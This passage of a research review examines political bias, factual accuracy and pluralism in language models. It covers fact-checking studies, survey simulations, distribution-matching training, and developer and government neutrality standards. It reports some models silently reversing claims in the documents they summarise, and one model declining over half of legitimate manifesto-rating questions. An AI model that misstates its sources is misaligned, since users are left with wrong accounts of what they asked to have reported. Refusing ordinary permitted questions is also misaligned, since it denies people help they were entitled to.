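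Reporting how opinion is divided doesn't fully answer the question either, because someone who asks about the climate wants to know about the climate. Wagner and Abend make a similar comparison with the shape of the Earth. One model samples "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "I'm not sure" 10%. Another always replies that most people believe the Earth is round, and that some believe it is flat despite the scientific evidence. They consider the second reply more accurate, and it is more accurate because it mentions the evidence.

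The chance of a wrong answer can also depend on who is asking. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 on politicised factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. Both models gave liberal answers more often to female users than to male users, and to Hispanic users than to White users. They gave conservative answers more often to older users, and to Black users than to White users. The study coded answers as liberal or conservative, not as true or false, but if the evidence supports one answer, as it does for extreme weather, any shift away from it makes the model less accurate for those users.

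### What accuracy means for each kind of question

A model's error rate on a settled fact is the share of its answers that get the fact wrong. When an empirical question is still open, nobody can mark an answer right or wrong, so an accurate reply describes the state of the evidence. If the reply includes a probability, researchers can check it against what happens later.

Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that a minimum wage increase will reduce employment in a particular city. Economists later measure the result, and do the same for many similar cases. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the increase reduced employment and 0 if it didn't.

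| How the model answers | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Says there is a 60% chance | 0.24 |
| Always says employment will fall | 0.40 |
| Says it will fall in 60% of answers and that it won't in 40% | 0.48 |

The sampled answers score twice as badly as the stated probability, although both use the same 60%. The same ratio holds for any probability *q*, because stating it gives an average score of *q*(1 − *q*), while sampling flat predictions at that rate gives 2*q*(1 − *q*). The example also assumes that the model starts from the right figure, but a frequency matcher will start from 80% if 80% of writers predict job losses.

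No future event will settle a pure dispute about values, such as whether the death penalty is wrong. Even if moral claims can be true, nobody has an answer key that both sides accept. A researcher who marked a model's answers as right or wrong would therefore be measuring agreement with their own view. A model can still make mistakes about the dispute, such as misstating an argument or the number of supporters.

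When people ask a model to report what someone else wrote or said, accuracy means faithfulness to the source, whether or not the source is right. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what the models treat as true in one and conflicted with it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the conflicting claim faithfully in 66.7% of its summaries, 32.3 percentage points less often than the agreeing one. A summary still counted as faithful if it added a separate disclaimer.

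Preference training made some of these changes harder to notice. On documents with misinformation or social bias, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 silently reversed the claim in 6.2% of summaries after instruction tuning and in 46.9% after preference training with DPO. But when simply asked to summarise political and other subjective documents, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time. Silent correction therefore seems a greater risk for false factual claims than for opinions, though models can be unfaithful in other ways. Lerner and Yvon, for example, found that translations were worse for some parties.

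### Training for truth and political lean

TruthfulQA, an early test of truthfulness, consists of questions designed to draw out common false beliefs. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language model research, summarises the TruthfulQA finding that larger models could write more fluently but less truthfully. One would expect this, since a better text predictor is also better at reproducing popular mistakes. The finding dates from before developers trained most models to be truthful.

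Such training may also have a political side effect. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They took the true answers from four sources:

- TruthfulQA
- FEVER, a set of claims based on facts in Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
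- 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote

Only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets had political content, and the researchers removed what they found. They started from Pythia base models in three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which gave 12 combinations of model and dataset. They had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. GPT-3.5 had written the pairs and was instructed to keep their style and length similar.

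The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the lean usually grew with model size. It was strongest on labour unions. The right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty.

Science questions can't establish whether the death penalty is justified or unions are good, so the reward models' scores must reflect something other than the truth of the political statements. Fulay and colleagues considered whether differences in style explained the lean. A much simpler model that used only short sequences of words showed a similar lean when trained on the GPT-4 and Gemini facts, but no consistent pattern on the other three sets. Style may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not most of it.

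The lean could also come from the Pythia models' pre-training text. If left-leaning positions appear more often alongside scientific writing, a model that learns to reward textbook facts may reward those positions too. GPT-3.5 may also have written more convincing statements for the left than for the right. Fulay and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Röttger and colleagues see the result as a sign that models can lean to one side on contested issues because of training aims that almost everyone accepts. They suggest that a model might favour same-sex marriage because developers trained it to encourage fairness and kindness. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that aligned models are bound to lean left, but the results on taxation and the death penalty make that hard to accept as a general rule. The paper also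 concedes that many studies of political bias use poor methods but argues that the number of studies is convincing, although studies that share a flaw can all be wrong in the same direction.

### Tests on facts that divide the parties

Most tests of political fact-checking use professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, all now superseded, on more than 6,000 claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had checked. For each claim, the models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or an option for not having enough information.

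On their own, the standard models had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six labels. Guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17. Reasoning before answering hardly helped, and web search helped moderately. When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best model scored 0.90. But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so that score mainly shows that a model can find the right article among several and copy its verdict.

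The scores are low partly because it is hard to agree on fine distinctions, such as the one between "true" and "mostly true". They also measure overall accuracy, so they can't show whether the models made more mistakes about one party's claims than the other's. The sources that the search models cited leaned strongly liberal, judging by which party's supporters had shared them on Twitter. This could affect accuracy, since in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), fact-checking chatbots' accuracy depended partly on which websites the researchers let them use.

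*@Grok Is This True?* examined about 1.67 million requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity to fact-check posts between February and September 2025. Both chatbots were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. In 13.6% of cases where both chatbots rated the same post, one called it true and the other false.

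*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested a GPT model on German politics with loaded questions that assumed a false claim about a party. The model had false beliefs about left-leaning parties more often. It was also more likely to reject false claims about the far-right AfD, even on subjects where it had little knowledge, so some of these rejections were probably responses to the party's name rather than the facts. Even when it had a strong correct belief, the model corrected false claims about the AfD only 57% of the time, the highest rate for any party. These results don't show hostility to the AfD, because rejecting a false claim about a party can help or hurt it.

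### When falsehoods are unevenly spread

If one party's supporters spread more false claims, an accurate model will correct that party's supporters more often and may look biased. There is some evidence for the premise. According to the LSE USAPP blog (2025), researchers have found that conservative and pro-Trump users of X are more likely to share posts that refer to low-quality sources. Ratings by Grok and Perplexity support this finding, as do earlier ratings by professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people.

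Suppose 30 of 100 posts from one party are false, and 15 of 100 from the other. A perfect fact-checker would correct the first party twice as often. To correct both equally often, it would have to overlook some of the first party's false posts or mark some of the second party's true posts as false.

But the choice of questions can produce the same pattern. Suppose each party's supporters believe 50 popular falsehoods, and a test includes 30 of one party's and 10 of the other's. A perfectly accurate model would contradict the first party three times as often, even though both parties' supporters believe the same number of falsehoods. Somebody always chooses what to check. On X, both Democrats and Republicans asked for checks on Republican posts more often. If users picked only the most doubtful Republican posts and were less selective about Democratic ones, a larger share of the checked Republican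 posts would be false. The larger number of requests would not by itself have this effect.

The mix of true and false claims in a test also affects the error rate. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts with PolitiFact's. The model recognised 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52.2% of the true or mostly true ones. Suppose it treats both parties alike, but 80% of the claims tested from party A are false and only 40% of those from party B:

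| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in the test | 80% | 40% |
| Errors on false claims | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Errors on true claims | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Errors overall | 16% | 32% |

The model makes twice as many mistakes about party B's claims only because the parties differ in their mix of true and false claims. This can look like unfair treatment of party B. A sound test would therefore compare the parties' true claims with each other and their false claims with each other, using claims selected before anyone had judged them. There is fairly good evidence that chatbots correct Republicans more often, but it doesn't establish that they make more mistakes about Republicans' claims.

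In the 2026 preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. They chose the misconceptions with both parties in mind and divided them by party into two groups of three. One group covered subjects such as rent control and trade deficits, and the other covered subjects such as tax cuts and immigration. The conversations made people less likely to believe the misconceptions, but a short message saying that the model was biased against their party reduced this effect by 28%. A reputation for bias can therefore leave people with less accurate beliefs even if the model's answers are correct.

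### Accuracy about the people in each camp

Polls provide true answers about what people think, even on questions of value. Researchers have used them to test whether models exaggerate the differences between parties. (Models can also misrepresent individuals, as in the quotations that Tam's steered model invented.)

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten scales from the American National Election Studies. One scale runs from 1, for government health insurance, to 7, for private insurance. They compared the answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves, using this formula for Republicans:

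$$\text{predicted average} = R + \gamma\,(R - D)$$

*R* and *D* are the real averages for Republicans and Democrats, and *γ* is zero if the prediction is correct. If *R* is 5 and *D* is 3, a *γ* of 0.44 means a prediction of 5.9 for Republicans, and a *γ* of 0.89 means a prediction of 6.8. People who answered the same questions about the parties had an average *γ* of 0.44. GPT-4 had 0.89, and the other models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, with large differences between questions.

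Part of this exaggeration may arise because the question was about the parties, and a party's leaders and platform can be more extreme than its average supporter. That can't fully explain why the models gave more extreme answers than people who were asked the same question, unless the models had more information about the platforms. Warning the models about the tendency to exaggerate reduced a related measure in five of the six.

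A model can also get the average difference right while making each party's supporters too alike. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, had models answer as individual Democrats and Republicans in surveys about how the two parties see each other. The "hostility gap" compares how favourably a party's supporters and opponents rate it. The "subversion gap" compares how willing people think the other party is to undermine democracy with what that party's supporters say about themselves. Cohen's *d* divides a gap by the typical spread of individual answers. These are the figures reported for Democrats:

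| | Hostility gap | Cohen's *d* | Subversion gap | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, detailed personas | 1.26 | 3.6 | 0.46 | 3.6 |
| Mistral Small (base), list of traits | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small (base), long life story | 1.02 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 1.2 |

GPT-4o's subversion gap was almost exactly right, but its simulated people varied only about half as much as real ones. If the answers followed two bell curves with equal spreads, the curves for Democrats and Republicans would overlap by about 35% among real people and about 7% among simulated ones.

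By contrast, when Kang and colleagues gave Mistral Small only a list of demographic traits, its simulated Democrats and Republicans barely differed. Long life stories written as interviews brought the gaps between the parties closer to the real ones. Comparing Mistral Small with GPT-4o can't show that post-training causes exaggeration, because the models differ in many other ways and received different prompts.

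Newer studies also find errors in both directions. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) had models generate social networks for survey respondents. Some models separated Democrats from Republicans more than the respondents' own reports did, while others mainly underestimated people's contact with Republicans.

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models predicted individuals' answers to a question about vaccine safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by an average of 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. The errors were 1.23 and 0.58 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.86 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4-mini. The difference between the parties was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose predictions were also shifted furthest towards scepticism. This would be expected if the model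 exaggerated Republicans' doubts about vaccines, but the average errors alone don't show whether its predictions were too sceptical or not sceptical enough.

One reason for such mistakes may be that writers compare parties more often than they measure them. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much parties in Japan and South Korea emphasised various issues in their manifestos. Given four parties, the models correctly picked the one that emphasised an issue most 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. But when they rated a single party's emphasis on a four-level scale, they were right only 22.4% of the time, while always choosing the lowest level would have been right 37.9% of the time.

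The second task was harder for reasons that had little to do with political knowledge. The levels had names such as "a moderate focus", which meant between 5% and 10% of the manifesto, and a model could know the percentage but choose a different name. Claude Sonnet also declined to answer more than half of these questions, which counted against it. When the prompt included the correct level for each party, accuracy rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale when they were given the facts.

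## What a politically neutral distribution would be

Evidence can't settle whether the minimum wage should go up, so an assistant that gets every fact right still has to decide how to respond when a user asks. People could judge its neutrality by at least five different standards, and most answers that meet one of them fail another. Developers and governments have written down some of what they expect, and researchers have tested whether chatbots meet those expectations, though the results often depend on the kind of answer the test requires.

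### Five standards applied to one question

Suppose that 60% of a country's adults want a higher minimum wage and 40% don't. Suppose also that 75% of the training texts that take a side are in favour. If 100 people ask an assistant whether the minimum wage should go up, the five standards would produce these answers:

| Standard | In favour | Against | Sets out both views | Declines to take a side |
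|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each side | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The public's split | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The training data's split | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| All main views in one answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Declining to take a side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Equal probability does not require measuring public opinion, and neither side can complain that the assistant argues for the other more often. But the result depends on how one counts the sides. Some opponents of a minimum wage rise want to freeze the minimum wage and others want to abolish it. If these count as separate positions, equal probability for all three produces about 67 answers against a rise and 33 in favour out of every 100. The standard also gives a listed position with hardly any supporters as much weight as the most popular one.

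Matching the public avoids both problems, because the shares come from a poll and splitting a camp in two doesn't enlarge it. Taken together, the assistant's answers then resemble those of a representative group of citizens. The main objection is that an assistant with users worldwide has no single public. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Mexico City or Miami. Matching opinion also favours whatever is popular at the time. A model that matched American opinion during the Second World War would mostly have defended the internment of Japanese Americans.

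The training data's split is the natural standard for a base model, whose task is to predict text, and it doesn't require the developer to choose a population or a list of views. It is much harder to defend for an assistant. The 75% depends on who writes most, which websites block crawlers and how many duplicates the developer removes, and none of these is a reason for users to hear more from one side. (Equal perplexity for every party, the test that Lerner and Yvon proposed, also concerns predicting text rather than giving advice.)

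Another drawback of sampling one-sided answers, in any proportion, is that each person hears only one side, chosen at random. Under the public's split, 60 of every 100 people would hear only the case for a rise, and the other 40 would hear only the case against.

Putting all the main views in one answer solves this, and it gives users what they need to make up their own minds. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. For the minimum wage, a list based on the positions of parties in parliament might contain only raising it and freezing it, while one based on economists' proposals might add regional rates or wage subsidies. Opinion polls would produce a third list. Robertson's test includes a position only if informed people would acknowledge good reasons for it, which would exclude some views that many voters hold for religious or personal reasons. Even with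 an agreed list, an answer can favor one side through the order of the arguments or by presenting some more carefully than others. Giving each view equal space can also mislead users when part of the question is factual and the evidence mostly supports one side.

The best argument for declining to take a side is that a company with hundreds of millions of users could otherwise influence elections. The drawback is that people who wanted a recommendation don't get one. An assistant can also decline unevenly, for example by avoiding judgments about one party's policies while freely criticising another's. An assistant can decline to take a side and still explain the arguments for all the main views. Most of the developers' rules described below are meant to achieve some version of that combination.

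### Distributional, Overton and steerable pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three ways in which a model can accommodate people who disagree:

- Distributional pluralism means that the model's answers, taken over many samples, match a chosen spread of views. If a share *q*(*v*) of the population holds view *v*, the model expresses *v* with probability *q*(*v*).
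- Overton pluralism means that a single answer sets out the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully expresses a particular view when the prompt asks for it. In-context steerability is a measure of this.

A model can have any one of these without the other two. Here are three imaginary assistants, with the public's 60/40 split as the distributional target:

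| What the assistant does | Distributional | Overton | Steerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a rise in 60% of answers and opposes it in 40%, even if a user asks for a particular side | Yes | No | No |
| Always sets out both views, even if a user asks for a speech for one side | No | Yes | No |
| Supports a rise whenever the user doesn't specify a side, but argues for either side on request | No | No | Yes |

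The last assistant shows default collapse but is no less steerable. Dierking and colleagues retrained copies of Llama 3.1 to recognise both perspectives, and those copies behaved much like this assistant in multiple-choice tests.

Individual users also can't see distributional pluralism. Someone who gets one answer against a higher minimum wage can't tell whether the assistant gives that answer 40% of the time or every time. Even an auditor would need about 80 sampled answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that splits 60/40 from one that splits 75/25 at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The distribution matters more to a researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey, or to a society that doesn't want millions of people to hear the same side.

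How steerable a model is depends on what users ask it to do. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 50 public-policy questions to several models in different ways. When asked to argue for a side, every model did so almost completely, whatever its usual position. When the user stated a preference and asked for advice, the models followed that preference less, but their own usual positions influenced the answers as much as before. A model could therefore appear fully steerable in a test based on speeches even though its advice leans towards one side. But perhaps advice shouldn't be fully steerable, because an adviser who always recommends what the user already prefers isn't much use.

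### Training a model towards a chosen spread

Ordinary RLHF can turn a small difference in reward into a nearly fixed answer. Dierking and colleagues propose an alternative in which the developer specifies a "pluralism target", a distribution *q* that states how often each perspective should appear on questions with several reasonable answers. If *p* is the model's actual distribution over perspectives, training then maximises

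$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{starting model}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Without the last term, this is the standard objective. A smaller *η* means a stronger pull towards the target. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best solution lies between the target and the distribution that ordinary RLHF would produce:

$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(v)^{1-\alpha}\, q(v)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta + \eta}$$

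In the earlier example, RLHF with a reward gap of 0.2 and a *β* of 10 raised the probability of supporting a higher minimum wage from 60% to 92%. With a 60/40 target, the probability would be 80% if *η* were 10 and 64% if *η* were 1. As *β* increases, the probability approaches 100% under ordinary RLHF but never exceeds 65% with the target and *η* at 1.

The target changes only how often each perspective appears. Among the answers that support a rise, those with the highest rewards remain the most probable, so in theory a developer could make answers clearer or more polite without changing the mix of political perspectives.

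To apply the idea, Dierking and colleagues developed "stance-distribution matching". A language model identifies which prompts are relevant to the values in question, then rates each response on a seven-point scale between two opposing perspectives. Estimating the spread of ratings separately for every prompt would take too many samples, so the method compares the target with the ratings pooled over all relevant prompts.

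Pooling makes a 50/50 target easier to meet, because an assistant could do so by always taking the left-wing position on the minimum wage and always taking the right-wing position on gun control. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that a model could meet the target by answering each question one-sidedly, but they say a pooled target is arguably more natural because the mix of perspectives across different prompts is what matters in use. That may be reasonable for broad cultural values, but many people would say that the assistant in this example has two biases.

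They tried the method on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using the same cultural dilemmas as their other experiments. In each of two runs, a reward favoured one side of one pair of values, while the pluralism target applied to a different pair. In the first run, the default probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the target on the other pair fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Progress was slower in the second run partly because many questions involved both pairs of values, so the reward and the target conflicted.

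Neither target gave any weight to neutral answers. In the second run, the model moved closer to its target mainly because the share of neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%. It therefore gained distributional pluralism but gave fewer of the balanced answers that Overton pluralism requires. This resulted from the choice of target, and a developer could instead choose one that puts most of the weight in the middle of the scale.

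Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used real survey results as the target. Jo trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on questions from OpinionQA, with the shares of Americans who chose each option in place of a single correct answer. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those shares, for the same reason that pre-training leads to frequency matching. These are the average Wasserstein distances from the public's answers, where lower is better:

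| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| Original model, one temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Original model, best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained model, questions seen in training | 0.12 |
| Trained model, new questions | 0.13 |

Choosing the best temperature for each question requires knowing the survey result in advance, so the trained model's 0.13 on new questions is impressive. But using a single temperature for all questions achieved more than half of the trained model's improvement, even though temperature can't change which answers a model ranks highest. Much of the benefit of training may therefore have come from adjusting how spread out the probabilities were, rather than from learning which answers Americans favour.

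Jo also trained copies of the model on one topic and tested them on others. Training on almost any of the eight topics brought the answers on the others closer to the public's. Answers on trust in institutions were among those that improved most, after training on politics or COVID-19. The model could have learned how opinions on different subjects are related, but a general change in the spread of its answers would also bring them closer to the public's on every topic.

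The improvement doesn't seem to extend to the model's free-text answers. Jo sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no difference from the original model. Jo looked only for general trends and didn't rate the stance of each answer, so could have missed a small shift. Dierking and colleagues, by contrast, found that one-sided training on multiple-choice questions did change free text. Still, a model can match a population much better on survey questions while users who ask it about politics in their own words see little or no change.

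Training on survey answers also reduced the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions in almost every subject Jo reported. A separate copy, trained on the spread of answers from a television game show, often ended its stories too early and wrote jokes without punchlines. These side effects may be smaller in larger models, but they suggest that developers should test more than political answers after this kind of training.

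### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI's political bias evaluation, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal, neutral and conservative points of view. It checked responses for five faults: presenting a political opinion as the assistant's own, covering one side more fully than the other, dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, and refusing to engage without a good reason. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI asked for an objective point of view by default and a fair description of significant views, particularly those with reliable evidence behind them.

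Together, these documents call for setting out the main views without endorsing one. Refusing to discuss politics would fail, since unjustified refusals count as a fault. Because the documents emphasize evidence, a popular view doesn't automatically get equal space.

Anthropic's tests put more weight on steerable pluralism, because they check whether a model helps equally well with matched requests from opposing sides. But they also record whether responses acknowledge opposing perspectives, which is closer to Overton pluralism. The two can conflict when, for example, a persuasive speech includes the other side's best arguments, which acknowledges opposing views well but follows the user's request less closely.

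In Anthropic's 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, two Claude models on about 95%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. Grok 4.3 scored only 53% in the later comparison in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Either Grok changed greatly between versions or the score depends heavily on the details of the test. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

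President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (quoted in Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

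The order comes closest to the standard of declining to take a side, though it lets a model argue a position on request. But it partly concerns what developers intend, and the same answers could come from a deliberate choice or an unplanned lean in the training data. A model that leans left only because web text does might not break the ban on deliberate partisan judgments, though an agency could still decide it isn't a neutral tool. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Schaul reports that Democrats feared the order could tilt AI to the right.

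None of these documents recommends a 50/50 or 60/40 split between one-sided answers. This seems sensible for an assistant that talks to one user at a time, since a user who gets a one-sided answer gains nothing when someone else gets the opposite one.

### Six models before Sweden's election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted IssueBench to Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They used 107 policy proposals, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", mostly from online quizzes that match voters with parties. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks in neutral, positive and negative wordings and collected 148,302 Swedish-language responses from six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the stance of each response.

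With the neutral wording, the models differed greatly in how often they wrote balanced texts. The table counts the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts had the same label:

| Model | Neutral | In favour | Against | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0 | 54 |
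| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0 | 48 |

"In favour" means in favour of the proposal, whichever party made it. No model mostly opposed any proposal, although the list includes both a new wealth tax and lower taxes, and both adopting the euro and leaving the European Union. The wording of the prompts may partly explain this. One example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and most people would write a favourable one.

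The scores on two proposals about gender support this explanation. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender. They also averaged +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a position of the Christian Democrats and the nationalist Sweden Democrats. Few people hold both views, so the models seem to have tended to argue for whatever the prompt proposed.

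Comparisons between models are more informative, because every model received the same prompts. Grok was more conservative than the others on a third legal gender (−0.46) and on repealing the Act (+1.92). It was also more supportive of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22, compared with an average of −0.03 for the others) and of prison sentences for children (+1.40, compared with +0.63).

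An average such as Grok's −0.46 can also hide differences between the texts that individual users see. Of Grok's 77 texts on the third legal gender, 12 were in favour, 25 were neutral, 37 were against and 3 were refusals. The study used a temperature of 0, so this spread came from the different writing tasks. A user who asked for a speech could have received the opposite stance from one who asked for an analysis.

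All six models were highly steerable by explicit instructions. On average, they argued for a proposal in 83–93% of texts when the prompt called it a good idea, and against it in 97–99% when the prompt called it a bad one. But only GPT usually wrote balanced texts by default.

Bruinsma and colleagues also measured each model's average distance from the eight parties in parliament. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models don't support any party and often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

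This measure is a weak test of neutrality. The study coded every party as mildly or strongly for or against each proposal, with no neutral position. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 away from every party, and closest to the one with the mildest positions. The models' actual distances were between 1.45 and 1.92. A model could also end up in the middle by favouring left-wing and right-wing proposals alike, as the two gender results suggest.

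The choice of country also affects the result. Röttger and colleagues found that models' texts were closer to the views of Democrats than of Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the political context matters, since Sweden is generally further left than the United States on taxes and welfare. A text that is centrist in Sweden could therefore be left-wing in the United States, and an assistant that tried to match public opinion would have to give different answers in each country. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because one used voters' opinions and the other used parties' positions.

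Bruinsma and colleagues hadn't finished checking the labels against human judgements. They also tested each prompt without any earlier conversation, although the Princeton audit of ChatGPT suggests that a user's history usually changes political answers only slightly.

### Shorter answers and a different verdict

Schaul's article reports a test that the Washington Post ran in June 2026, using political questions that researchers had designed. It classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these shares of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

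| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. Arya's result is striking because its developer, the social network Gab, promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI. If there were 30 questions, which would fit all the percentages, Claude and Grok differed by a single answer.

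GPT-5.5 did badly by the standard in OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, but that estimate covered all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with politics. The Post's figure covers only questions chosen because people disagree about them.

The Post's result also seems to contradict the Swedish study, in which GPT was the most balanced of the six models. The two tests used different languages and questions, and perhaps different versions of GPT, but the length of the answers could also matter. The Post limited them to 30 words, according to AInauten's summary of *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, while the Swedish study allowed about 1,000 tokens. A model that normally explains one side and then the other may have room for only one in 30 words. Gemini included both, so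 the limit doesn't fully explain the other models' one-sided answers, but a model's score on Overton pluralism can still depend on how long its answers are allowed to be.

Which way a model leans can also depend on the questions. The Decoder notes that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the Post's test, in line with the public views of Elon Musk, whose company developed it, and suggests that somebody deliberately adjusted the model on certain topics. The Swedish results on gender fit that pattern but can't show what caused it. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study of more than 3,100 news questions, in which Grok's biased answers mainly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. A single left-right score for Grok would therefore depend on how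 many questions about gender and migration a test included.

### A preference for existing policy

An assistant can also favour the status quo, which has no fixed place on the left-right scale. Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested chatbots for this bias. In one of their examples, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a politician's aide asks about a proposal to stop wind turbines while birds are migrating, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. If the rule already exists and the aide asks about scrapping it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

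The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This gave 4,800 prompts for each of six models. On average, the models recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% when it was new. Differences between models accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so the preference seems common to all of them.

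Some caution about change can be reasonable, because repealing a policy has drawbacks and somebody may have had good reasons for introducing it. But those drawbacks would have to be large to explain a doubling of the approval rate across such different trade-offs. One possible cause is that support for change is often split between many proposals, as in the earlier tax example. But this experiment offered only one alternative at a time, so such splitting could have affected the results only through patterns the models had learned in training.

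Tests that compare left-wing with right-wing requests would probably miss a preference for existing policies, since those may come from either side. But an assistant that advised against most changes would help whichever party had written the current laws, and its lean would reverse if the other party took power and passed new ones.

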